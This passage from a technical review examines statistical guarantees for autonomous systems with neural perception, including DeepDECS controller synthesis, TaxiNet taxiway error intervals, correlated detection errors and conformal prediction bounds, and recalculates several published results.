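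An earlier version of the work, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues' *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), reports how close the resulting trade-offs came to those with perfect perception. The average distance was 0.20 without checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both, so either check alone brought most of the gain. That version required a collision-free probability of only 0.75, which a robot that never waits would have met.

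The earlier version also tested the controllers in the robot simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The measured collision rates and times came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This is good evidence that the model's calculations are right, but weaker evidence that its predictions would hold in a real warehouse, because the same simulator had produced the data for training and testing the network.

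The requirement is also weaker than its wording suggests, because Calinescu and colleagues state it for the robot's whole journey but model only the trip from one waypoint to the next. If each trip has a 0.9 probability of being collision-free, the probability for a journey of ten trips is 0.35. Even the controller with a probability of 0.988 per trip achieves only 0.89 over ten trips.

### Keeping a driver attentive

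The second case study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data from the car. The network's training and test data came from a study of people in a driving simulator. Every four seconds, the controller turns each of three alerts (visual, acoustic and haptic) on or off, so it has eight options.

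Over a 45-minute trip, expected risk must not exceed 100 points and expected nuisance must not exceed 6,000. Each observation of a semi-attentive driver adds one risk point, and each observation of an inattentive driver adds four. A driver who was otherwise fully attentive could therefore be inattentive for at most 100 seconds on average. Alerts add more nuisance points when the driver is already attentive, up to 20 for all three at once.

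With one check, the controller must choose one of eight alert combinations in each of six cases, which gives 8⁶ or 262,144 possible controllers, and more checks multiply this number. Calinescu and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best controllers found so far, for five hours on five processors. PRISM verified the requirements for each candidate, but the search may have missed the best trade-offs.

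Here the confidence check was much more useful than the robustness check. In the earlier version, the average distance from the trade-offs with perfect perception was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check alone, 48 with the confidence check alone and 41 with both. These distances combine risk and nuisance points without rescaling them, so they mostly reflect nuisance, which has a much larger range. Running both checks took about 110 milliseconds per prediction, well within the four seconds between observations.

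Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers for both systems as if the network were always right. In both systems, the actual results differed from the predicted ones. For the driver, no controller on the predicted trade-off curve met both requirements, and for the robot, only two points on the curve met the limit of 0.9. These results favour modelling the errors over ignoring them.

### Is the network's uncertainty irreducible?

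Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance and remains however much one learns, as with the next throw of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, so more information reduces it. Someone who doesn't know whether a die is fair can find out by throwing it many times.

Calinescu and colleagues describe the uncertainty that DeepDECS handles as aleatory, because the network is already trained and does not learn during operation. The term is reasonable for uncertainty about whether the next answer will be wrong, since a fixed network under fixed conditions has a fixed error rate, and a controller that receives only the answer and the check results can't predict individual errors.

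The network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses, an error rate of 9.5%, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 8.7% to 10.3%. More test data would narrow this interval without any change to the network, so the uncertainty about the error rate's value is epistemic by the article's definition. So is the uncertainty about the other probabilities in the models, such as the chance of meeting another agent, which come from records of earlier runs.

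Even the first part of the uncertainty is irreducible only for a controller with a given set of signals. The confidence check provides additional information. Once the controller knows that the check passed, the probability of a false alarm falls from 22% to 5%.

DeepDECS treats the measured shares as the true probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for p(k, k′, v) is exact only as the test set grows to infinity, but still call the resulting controllers "guaranteed" to meet the requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DeepDECS, note that DeepDECS does not analyze confidence intervals.

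For many of the robot's controllers, this makes no practical difference. If the error rates were somewhat worse than measured, a collision-free probability of 0.988 would still be far above 0.9. But a search for the fastest acceptable controller tends to end close to the limit. In the published grid, the fastest controller that meets the requirement always waits after a predicted collision that passes the check, and waits with probability 0.4 after one that fails it. Its collision-free probability is 0.904 on the point estimates. Dividing an error level of 5% equally among the eight probabilities in the PRISM command gives simultaneous intervals. With these, the lower bound on the controller's collision-free probability is just under 0.900, so even 49,000 samples are not enough to decide whether it meets the requirement.

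A finer grid would make this worse, because the search could then find a controller whose estimated probability is exactly 0.9. Its true probability would be below the limit about half the time.

The size of the test set is unclear. Elsewhere, the article describes it as a fifth of 20,000 samples, half of them collisions. That would give about 2,000 collision samples instead of 5,621, and the intervals for missed collisions would be about 1.7 times as wide.

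### More checks, fewer observations

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check cannot make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. They add that a check with random results would do no harm, because the measurements would show that it is uninformative. Both statements are true if the probabilities are known exactly.

With finite data, a random check will look slightly informative. If a coin flip sorted the robot's test samples into two groups, 280 of the 533 missed collisions might land in the first and 253 in the second. The search would treat this difference as real and rely more on the network in the second group. Predicted performance would improve while actual performance stayed the same or got worse.

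Each further check makes such accidents more likely because it leaves fewer observations per group. Of the 2,482 collision courses that passed the confidence check, the network missed 7.3%, with a 95% interval from 6.3% to 8.3%. If three more checks each halved the groups, each group would have about 310 samples, and the interval for a group with the same share of misses would be about 5% to 11%. The extra groups do little harm if the controller is fixed in advance, because errors in the separate estimates largely cancel out, but they are a danger if the controller is chosen using those estimates, because the choice can then fit their errors.

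In both case studies, one of the four groups had no samples, because every input that passed one of the checks also passed the other. The model gives such a group probability zero, so the controller's response to it has no effect on any verified property, and the search may choose any response. If such an input occurs in operation, the robot could proceed when it should wait. A designer can prevent this by requiring the most cautious action for every group with little or no data.

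Simultaneous intervals solve this problem, as they did for the client that chose between two services. If they cover all the network's probabilities, the designer can compare thousands of controllers by their worst cases and pick any controller without losing confidence. The robot's controller with 0.988 has a lower bound of 0.986. The intervals also show the drawback of adding checks, because more groups require more intervals, and each must be wider.

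*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to networks that change by measuring the updated network's errors and synthesising a new controller during operation. If there is little labelled data for the new version, the confidence intervals for its error rates will be wide, and a controller based on point estimates will be least reliable just after an update.

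## What did confidence intervals show for a vision system that guides aircraft on taxiways?

Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the probabilities of two failures in an aircraft guided by TaxiNet: leaving the taxiway and turning too far from the taxiway's direction. Based on their counts, the aircraft in the model leaves the taxiway within three moves with a probability of about 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.014. For more than three moves, FACT could not finish the calculation within two hours. A run-time check on the network cuts both failure probabilities by more than half.

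### From camera images to a Markov chain

On the 11,108 test images, the 24-layer TaxiNet misjudged the aircraft's distance from the centre line by 1.2 metres on average and its heading by 7.9 degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer, but only from one waypoint to the next, because a separate planning layer sets the route. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore consider a short horizon sufficient.

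Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the number of states finite by dividing the taxiway's 16-metre width into five strips of 3.2 metres, and the permitted headings, from −35 to 35 degrees, into three ranges of about 23 degrees: left, straight and right. The aircraft enters an error state if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline, and so off the taxiway, or if its heading is beyond 35 degrees in either direction, which is too far to manoeuvre easily.

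The confusion matrix for headings appeared earlier, where "one side" meant left and "other side" meant right. The matrix for positions, below, combines the two strips on each side in the vision system's answers because the controller treats them alike.

| True position | Answer: left | Answer: centre | Answer: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 246 | 152 | 0 | 398 |
| Left | 1,003 | 1,686 | 4 | 2,693 |
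| Centre | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 4,084 |
| Right | 4 | 1,119 | 2,181 | 3,304 |
| Far right | 0 | 151 | 478 | 629 |

TaxiNet identified the correct strip for 62% of the images and the correct heading for 70%. It confused left and right positions eight times, but it classified 211 of the 1,972 images with the aircraft heading right as heading left, an error that turns out to matter more than any other. Păsăreanu and colleagues' remark that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as taking left for right, is therefore nearly true of positions but not of headings.

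In each round of the model, the network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, the controller steers, and the aircraft moves. If the network places the aircraft in the centre, the controller turns right if the estimated heading is "left", turns left if it is "right", and otherwise does not turn. If the network places the aircraft left of the centre, the controller turns right unless the estimated heading is already "right", in which case it does not turn. The rules for the other side mirror these. A turn changes the heading by one range. The aircraft then moves one strip in the direction of its new heading, or stays in its strip if it is heading straight.

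The chain records the true position and heading, the network's two outputs, the steering action and the stage within the round. These variables allow at most 6,480 combinations per round, and the aircraft can never reach most of them. A constant N limits the number of rounds. The count starts at 1, so N = 4 means three moves.

### Working an interval back to its counts

Păsăreanu and colleagues asked for the probability of reaching each of the two error states when the aircraft starts in the centre of the taxiway, heading straight. They set no limit on either probability, so the intervals can't show whether a requirement is satisfied or violated. The inputs to FACT were the parametric chain and eight sets of counts, one for each true position and one for each true heading.

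The published intervals, for confidence levels from 95% to 99%, appear only as charts. The published counts are enough to recalculate them, though, because with three moves there are few ways to leave the taxiway. About 99% of the probability comes from a single sequence of events:

1. In the centre and heading straight, the controller wrongly turns right. This happens mostly when the network answers "centre" and "left", with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Answers of "left" for the position add 0.010, which makes 0.266.
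2. The aircraft is now in the right strip and heading right, but the controller goes straight instead of turning back. It does so on the answers "centre" and "straight" (0.339 × 0.377 = 0.128), on "right" and "left" (0.660 × 0.107 = 0.071), and very rarely on "left" and "right" (0.001). The total is 0.199.
3. In the far right strip, the controller goes straight again, with probability 0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

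The product is 0.0091. For an interval, all the answer probabilities in the model need simultaneous limits. There are 24 of them, three answers in each of eight situations. Dividing an error level of 5% equally among them raises the multiplier in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 3.08. The probability that the network reads a right heading as left, for example, is 211/1,972 or 0.107, and its interval runs from 0.087 to 0.130. The extreme values of the three steps follow directly, since each answer probability pushes the result in one direction:

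| Step | Lowest | Estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right from the centre | 0.244 | 0.266 | 0.289 |
| Goes straight in the right strip | 0.174 | 0.199 | 0.225 |
| Goes straight in the far right strip | 0.140 | 0.172 | 0.208 |
| All three | 0.0060 | 0.0091 | 0.0136 |

Leaving on the left side adds at most 0.0002 to the probability, so the 95% interval is [0.0060, 0.0138]. If the model is right, any requirement to keep the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves below 0.006 is violated at this confidence level.

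In their FACT analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues ignored transitions that never occurred in their data. Including these unobserved errors in the recalculation raises the upper ends of the intervals by less than 4%. Leaving them out would matter more for a network with fewer errors, because unobserved errors would then make up most of the remaining risk.

The vertical axes of the published charts go up to 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far, which suggests that the published intervals extend well above the recalculated ones. One possible reason is that FACT printed intervals with extra width, as it did for the web application. Another is an error in the FACT input that Păsăreanu and colleagues print in the extended version of their article. For the unguarded system, the input swaps two of the counts for the centre strip, giving 604 "left" outputs and 40 "right" outputs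 instead of the reverse. If FACT ran on that input, its intervals surround estimates of 0.014 for leaving the taxiway and 0.025 for turning too far, instead of the 0.009 and 0.017 that the correct counts give.

### Which images would narrow the interval

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers narrow wide intervals by adding data, using the confusion matrices as a guide. In the calculation above, about 70% of the sampling variance in the probability of leaving the taxiway comes from the 1,972 images with the aircraft heading right, because their error rates enter both the second and the third step. Another 17% comes from the 629 images of the far right strip. More images of an aircraft in the centre and heading straight, which are the easiest to collect, would barely narrow the interval.

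A normal approximation to the combined sampling error would also narrow the 95% interval to about 0.008 to 0.010, less than a third as wide as the one built from 24 separate intervals. The approximation gives up the worst-case guarantee, but it is probably accurate here because there are thousands of images and no very rare error dominates the result.

### Why FACT stopped at three moves

Using point estimates, PRISM calculated the probability of leaving the taxiway for N = 30 in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. With FACT, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get beyond N = 4 in two hours. Leaving the taxiway was the harder of the two properties to analyze. They considered fPMC, which splits a chain into fragments, but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

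The property expression grows with the horizon, but the number of unknowns stays the same. Each move multiplies a term by two probabilities, one for the position and one for the heading, so terms contain up to six factors at N = 4 and eight at N = 5. The number of terms also grows quickly if the tool expands the expression. The three-step calculation was easy because it left the expression factored.

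An interval Markov chain does not need the expression. Its adversary can change the error rates at every step, but for three moves this widens the range only from [0.0060, 0.0138] to about [0.0056, 0.0148]. Each move takes the same amount of computation, so an interval for N = 30 should take seconds at most.

The longer horizon is useful because the aircraft in the model fails in nearly half of all runs of 29 moves (N = 30). Continuing the published model to that length with point estimates gives a probability of about 0.21 that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and about 0.25 that it turns too far, and either failure ends the run. The system was at an early stage, and according to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the industrial partner cared more about trends than about exact probabilities.

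### The run-time guard

A run-time guard checks the network's result for each image before the controller uses it. DeepDECS used confidence and robustness checks, but these were impractical for TaxiNet, partly because it outputs two numbers instead of scores for classes. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead mined rules from the network's internal values. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues had already applied this technique to TaxiNet in *Case Study* (2021).

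A rule is a list of conditions on individual neurons that tend to be true at the same time when the network is wrong. The example in the article has eight conditions on seven neurons in the layers just before the output. If all eight are true, the rule predicts an error of more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. The network calculates the neuron values anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

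When an image fails the check, the system takes another. After M failures in a row, it stops and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. TaxiNet gave the correct heading for 76% of the images that passed and 42% of those that failed. Among images with a right heading, it classified 76 of the 1,596 that passed (5%) as left, compared with 135 of the 376 that failed (36%).

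The guard therefore removes a large share of the most harmful error. The table shows results for three moves, recalculated from the published counts with the same method as above. The intervals with the guard do not include the small effect of stopping.

| Failure | Guard | Estimate | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | No | 0.009 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.015 |
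| Leaves the taxiway | Yes | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.002 to 0.008 |
| Turns too far | No | 0.017 | 0.012 to 0.027 | 0.011 to 0.028 |
| Turns too far | Yes | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

The slight overlap between the intervals with and without the guard is no reason to doubt that the guard works. Wide simultaneous intervals are a poor way to compare two systems, and the difference between 5% and 36% is far too large to be chance. A better reason for caution would be that the rules came from the same images used to measure their benefit. Rules would look more accurate on the images they were fitted to than on new ones, so a developer should mine the rules on one set of images and count the errors on another.

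Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the probability of stopping is very small. In their model, each image fails the check with probability 0.179, regardless of the aircraft's position or of earlier images, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The true figure is probably higher. Images of an aircraft that is heading straight fail 21% of the time, which raises the chance of three failures to about 1%. Failures may also be linked. If one image fails because the sun is shining into the camera, another taken a moment later will probably fail too. If every repeat had the same result as the first image, the system would stop whenever the first image failed, which is about one time in five, however many repeats it allowed.

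### What the intervals assume

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are drawn independently from the distribution of images the camera will capture in operation, and that this distribution doesn't change. They call relaxing this assumption challenging but important. The assumption is strong for an outdoor camera, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) later counted TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark scenes.

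The chain also treats errors in successive rounds as independent, given the true position and heading. The probability of 0.0091 is a product of three probabilities only because of this independence.

To keep the model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that errors in position and heading are independent, although one bad image could easily cause both errors. In the second step above, the answers "centre" and "straight" are both wrong, and the model gives them a joint probability of 0.339 × 0.377 = 0.128. If the two errors occurred together as often as the counts permit, the joint probability would be 0.339. Applying the same reasoning to all three steps raises the probability of leaving the taxiway to about 0.05, more than three times the upper end of the 95% interval. More images would not remove this uncertainty, because the two separate matrices don't record which errors coincide.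 A single confusion matrix for the 15 combinations of position and heading would be more precise, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note, but it would spread the same images over more rows and so widen the intervals.

The accuracy of the intervals also depends on how well the discrete model represents the aircraft and its controller. If the true heading is 11 degrees and the network estimates 12, the model counts the first as straight and the second as turned. The confusion matrix then records an error, and the controller in the model turns the aircraft by a whole range, about 23 degrees. A controller that steers in proportion to the estimates would barely change the steering. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying neural networks by sampling, uses such a controller in its own TaxiNet test, where one degree of error in the heading changes the steering angle by 0.44 degrees. The main cause of the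 first step towards leaving the taxiway is the 2,139 straight headings that TaxiNet classified as left, and many of these may be small errors of this kind.

The aircraft in that test taxis at 5 metres per second, so at a heading of 23 degrees it takes about 1.6 seconds to move sideways by one strip. The discrete model lets the controller act on only one image in that time, while a real controller could use many and correct a wrong turn long before the aircraft had crossed a strip. Both simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. No measurement confirms this, because Păsăreanu and colleagues left validating their models in simulation to future work.

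## Does the guarantee hold when a network's errors are correlated or depend on the situation?

The guarantee holds only if the model represents how errors are linked. A confidence interval for an error rate describes single answers, but an accident usually requires several wrong answers in a row. Engineers can add recent errors or scene conditions to the model, widen its intervals, or collect statistics on whole runs instead of single images.

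### Five looks at one obstacle

Suppose a detector missed 40 of 1,000 obstacles in a test with one image of each. The 95% Wilson interval for the probability of a miss is 0.030 to 0.054. A vehicle with this detector takes five images of an obstacle before it is too late to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in all five images is 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, with an interval of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

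But the 40 obstacles may all have been grey vans, which this detector misses at every look. The probability of missing an obstacle all five times would then be 0.04, nearly 400,000 times as high as if the misses were independent. The test counts are the same in both cases, so no confidence interval for the single-look rate can distinguish them. Without an assumption about dependence, the data support only an upper limit of 0.054 on the probability of five misses, because five misses cannot be more likely than one.

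Dependence can also make a failure less likely. If the vehicle has to recognise the obstacle at all five looks, it fails with probability 0.18 when misses are independent, but only 0.04 when all five looks give the same result.

The interval for the single-look rate is itself wrong if the test images come from video and the calculation treats them as independent. Suppose the 1,000 images show 200 obstacles five times each, and the detector misses the same eight obstacles every time. The count is still 40 misses in 1,000 images, but there are only 200 independent observations, so the correct interval is 0.020 to 0.077, more than twice as wide. Video does, however, show whether misses come in runs. If misses were independent, only about three of the 200 obstacles would be missed more than once, compared with eight in this example.

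*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated driving, makes this step explicit. The hazards it considers come from sequences of errors. For instance, a car may repeatedly misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle, get that vehicle's speed wrong as a result and turn left in front of it. The network processes one frame at a time, so the argument needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of the error rates for single frames. For the five looks, the expression is p⁵ if the errors are independent and p in the worst case. The expression can also differ between driving conditions.

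### Adding scene conditions or recent errors to the state

Errors often come in runs because they share a cause that lasts for several frames. Suppose 5% of obstacles appear in glare, where the detector misses half of them, and that it misses 1.6% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.04. If the glare lasts for all five looks and misses are otherwise independent, the probability of missing all five times is 0.05 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.0016, which is 15,000 times the probability calculated from the overall rate.

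A model can represent this by making glare part of the state, with a separate miss rate for each condition. Each rate is then estimated from less data. Among 1,000 test obstacles, about 50 would be in glare, and 25 misses among them give an interval of 0.37 to 0.63. If the share of obstacles in glare is known, the interval for missing all five times runs from about 0.0003 to 0.005. This interval is wide but contains the right answer, unlike the narrow interval from the overall rate, which was wrong by orders of magnitude.

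*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* takes this route. It analyses each scenario separately, then bounds the failure probability for any sequence of scenarios as a function of the sequence's length. The method assumes that the scenario and the discrete state fully determine the probabilities of the network's answers. Any other lasting influence breaks this assumption. If the detector always misses the same half of the obstacles in glare, the probability that it misses an obstacle all five times is 0.025 instead of 0.0016, even though its miss rate in glare is unchanged.

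Engineers who cannot identify the cause can add the network's recent errors to the state instead. If the state records only the last look, the model has one miss rate after a hit and another after a miss. In the glare example, the detector misses again after 32% of misses, so the modeled probability of five misses in a row is 0.04 × 0.32⁴, or about 0.0004. This is much closer to the true value than 1 in 10 million, but still only about a quarter of it. The model underestimates the probability because each further miss makes it more likely that glare is present, which a record of one look cannot represent. Recording more looks would help, but each additional look doubles the number of possible histories, and the histories that matter most are the rarest in the data.

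An easy check for correlated errors is to count the obstacles that the detector misses on two successive looks and compare that count with the number expected if errors were independent. With independent errors, the detector would miss between one and two of 1,000 obstacles on both looks. In the glare example, it misses about 13.

### How much dependence an interval model covers

In an interval MDP, an adversary picks each probability from its interval at every step. This covers dependence between errors only if the probability of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, always stays within the interval. If the interval for a miss is 0.030 to 0.054, the worst adversary can raise the probability of five misses in a row only to 0.054⁵, the same upper limit as before. In the glare example, however, the probability of a fifth miss after four is about 0.5, which is far above the interval.

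Wider intervals can account for correlated errors. If the probability of a miss is at most 0.054 on the first look, and engineers can show that it is at most 0.5 on each later look regardless of earlier results, then the probability of five misses in five looks is at most 0.054 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.003. They need data on sequences of images to justify the 0.5 limit, because the miss rate on single images doesn't measure how misses depend on earlier results.

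Errors that repeat are particularly harmful to a system that combines successive observations. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield, a program that blocks actions that could violate a safety requirement. The shield cannot observe the true state, so it keeps a set of beliefs, each assigning a probability to every possible state, and updates them after each action and observation. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with a high enough probability under every belief in the set. The shield takes the error rates from Clopper–Pearson intervals for each state and allows them to vary within these intervals at every step.

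Suppose such a shield starts with even odds that an obstacle is present, and the detector then reports five times that the road is clear. If the detector reports 95% of empty roads as clear, the updates reduce the probability of an obstacle to below one in a million, even with the miss rate at the upper end of its interval. If the last four reports add no information to the first, the correct probability is 4%. The guarantee covers sampling error in the rates, but the updates still count each report as new evidence.

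### Building a conservative model of perception

A network's error rate can also vary within a single state of the model. A detector recognises a car more easily from 30 metres than from 35, but a model may treat that whole range as one state. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-step method to build an interval MDP that accounts for both this variation and sampling error. Each data point pairs a true state, such as the distance to an obstacle, with the detector's output.

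1. Divide the range of true states into bins.
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of detection in each bin. For an overall error level α and m bins, each interval gets an error level of α/m.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes within the bin. To estimate these changes, fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection probability over the whole range. Then subtract the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin from the interval's lower end, and add it to the upper end.

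Their synthetic detector shows why the third step is necessary. It recognises an obstacle at distance x metres with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.50 at 35. With ten bins and 1,000 observations spread evenly across the bin from 30 to 35 metres, the second step typically gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.61. This interval contains the bin's average of 0.56 but not the probability at either edge of the bin. The third step widens it by 0.12 on each side, giving 0.39 to 0.73, which contains every value in the bin.

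The bin width is a compromise. Narrow bins contain few observations, so the second step gives wide intervals, but wide bins need a larger allowance for changes within them.

The other half of the model describes the controller and the vehicle. It has no probabilities, but it contains every next state the real vehicle could reach from anywhere in a bin. PRISM analyses the two halves together and returns the lowest and highest probabilities of meeting the requirement.

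Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these limits with confidence at least 1 − α. They show that each widened interval contains all the detection probabilities in its bin if the original interval contains their average. By the Bonferroni inequality, all the widened intervals contain their bins' detection probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − α. Every step of the real system then corresponds to a step that the model allows.

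The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues take this to mean that some logistic curve can describe the detector, and report that it was largely true in their case studies. But even if the true curve is logistic, the fitted one will sometimes be too flat, because its slope is an estimate. The full allowance on both sides is usually large enough to cover this error.

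The proof also assumes that the detector's probability of success depends only on the vehicle's current state, so earlier misses have no influence on it. The widened intervals cover some dependence between errors, for the reason given above, but the guarantee doesn't cover a detector that never recognises a particular van.

### Results for automatic braking

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and must stop more than 5 metres from it. The controller brakes lightly or fully, depending on speed and distance, but only in time steps when it detects the obstacle.

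With the synthetic detector, the calculated range contained the measured probability of stopping in time at every bin width. Without the third step, this was true only for very narrow bins. The range was still correct with 70% of the full allowance. The synthetic detector draws each answer independently, so this experiment could not test the effect of errors that come in runs.

The second experiment used the neural network YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detection results in 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 trials from the original starting point with the braking system in control. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash.

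| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the measured interval? |
|---|---|
| All three steps | At every bin width |
| Without the allowance for changes within bins | Only for narrow bins |
| Point estimates for each bin | Never |
| Confidence intervals from the logistic regression alone | Not for narrow bins |

The braking runs included any dependence between errors that the simulated camera and network produced, so their results are useful evidence that the widened intervals were wide enough for this scene. All 500 approaches were to the same car, so the results don't show that the intervals would be wide enough for a scene with more persistent errors.

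The intervals from the second step probably understate the sampling error in this experiment. The recordings contain about nine frames per approach in each 5-metre stretch, or about 4,300 frames per stretch in total. If those nine frames nearly always produce the same result, a stretch has only about 500 independent observations, and its interval should be almost three times as wide. Using one randomly chosen frame per approach in each stretch would avoid the problem.

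### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require a model of how one error leads to another. It uses a set of past errors to compute a bound that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in autonomous systems.

The method needs a score for each past case, such as the distance between a network's estimate and the true position. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest. The bound for error level α is the score at rank

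⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest.

The proof requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. If the required rank is greater than K, the bound is infinite, so a finite bound requires at least (1 − α)/α scores, which is 19 for a 95% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound.

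The 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. For a particular set of 99 scores, the share of new cases below the bound typically lies between 0.90 and 0.98. With 1,500 scores, it typically lies between 0.94 and 0.96. Lindemann and colleagues also give versions with a separate confidence level for the calibration data. In these, the probability of drawing a calibration set for which at least a share 1 − α of new cases stays below the bound is at least 1 − β. The simplest version replaces 1 − α in the procedure with 1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where K is the number of calibration scores. For 1,500 scores and α = β = 0.05, the level rises from 95% to about 98.2%.

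### Handling a whole trajectory

Whole runs are exchangeable if they start independently under the same conditions, so giving each run a single score allows any dependence within a run. Successive frames are not exchangeable with frames from other runs, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

For the detector, the score could be the longest run of consecutive misses during the five looks. Suppose engineers record 1,000 encounters. If misses are independent, about six encounters will contain two or more misses in a row, and the 99% bound will be one miss. If the detector always misses the same 40 obstacles, the bound will be five, even though the miss rate for a single look is the same in both cases.

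For a network that estimates a position, the natural score is the largest error in the run, so a large error at one time step determines the bound for the entire run. A separate bound for each time step avoids this but divides α among the steps, so a run of 90 steps would need at least 1,799 calibration runs for a 95% guarantee.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions instead, because errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on the time since it started. For each region, a run's score is its largest error while the vehicle is in that region. Each region i has an error level αᵢ, and these levels add up to α. By the Bonferroni inequality, the error then stays below the current region's bound throughout a new run with probability at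 least 1 − α.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions and, in one version, the error levels too. It looks for small bounds, giving more weight to regions the system visits often and to early time steps, whose errors have longer to grow. A region with large errors can get a larger share of α, which lowers its bound, just as FACT divides α among states. Unlike FACT, Geng and colleagues' method uses one set of runs for the search and another for the final bounds, so the search doesn't weaken the guarantee.

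The amount of calibration data limits the number of regions. With seven regions, equal levels and 1,500 calibration runs that all visit every region, each bound is the tenth-largest score. With nine regions and 1,000 runs, each bound is the fifth-largest score, so it depends on a few unusual runs.

The last step is reachability analysis. The program Verisig calculates a set of possible states for every time step, starting from all permitted initial states and allowing any perception error up to the bound for the region. If the vehicle ever leaves these sets, an error must have exceeded its bound earlier in the run. The probability that any error in a run exceeds its bound is at most α, so the vehicle stays inside the sets for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

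### The mountain car and the racing car

In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. In the other test, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using distance measurements from a laser scanner. Geng and colleagues generated 4,000 runs of each system and set half aside for testing. They compared their bounds with a method that optimises a separate bound for each time step.

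The total size in the table is the sum of the reachable sets' widths (mountain car) or areas (racing car) over all steps. Coverage is the share of test runs in which every error stayed within its bound, and its target was 95%.

| System | Bounds | Total size | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | By time step, best result | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Mountain car | 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 hours |
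| Mountain car | 4 regions | 5.25 | 95.2% | 111 hours |
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Racing car | By time step, best result | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |
| Racing car | 4 regions | 2.60 m² | 97.1% | 226 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |

For the mountain car, using seven regions reduced the total size by 21% but took more than five times as much computing time. The coverage of 94.2% is not evidence against the other method, because the choice of calibration and test runs can easily produce a difference of this size.

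The racing car results are much weaker than the article's description of "significantly smaller" reachable sets in both studies. The best area was only 0.5% smaller than with the time-based method, and four regions gave a larger area. The verified distance from the walls improved slightly, from at most 20.0 centimetres with time-based bounds to about 21 with the best division into regions. The higher coverage suggests that the Bonferroni inequality made the bounds somewhat conservative.

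Choosing the error levels individually rather than equally reduced the total size by at most 3.5% for the mountain car and 2% for the racing car.

The analysis takes a long time because it has to branch whenever a set of possible states spans two regions or permits two steering commands. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches when there are too many. Limiting the racing car analysis to 100 branches per step instead of 300 cut the computing time from 213 to 109 hours and increased the area by 6%, without changing the verified distance from the walls. With 25 branches, that distance fell from 21 to 9 centimetres.

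### Comparing the two approaches

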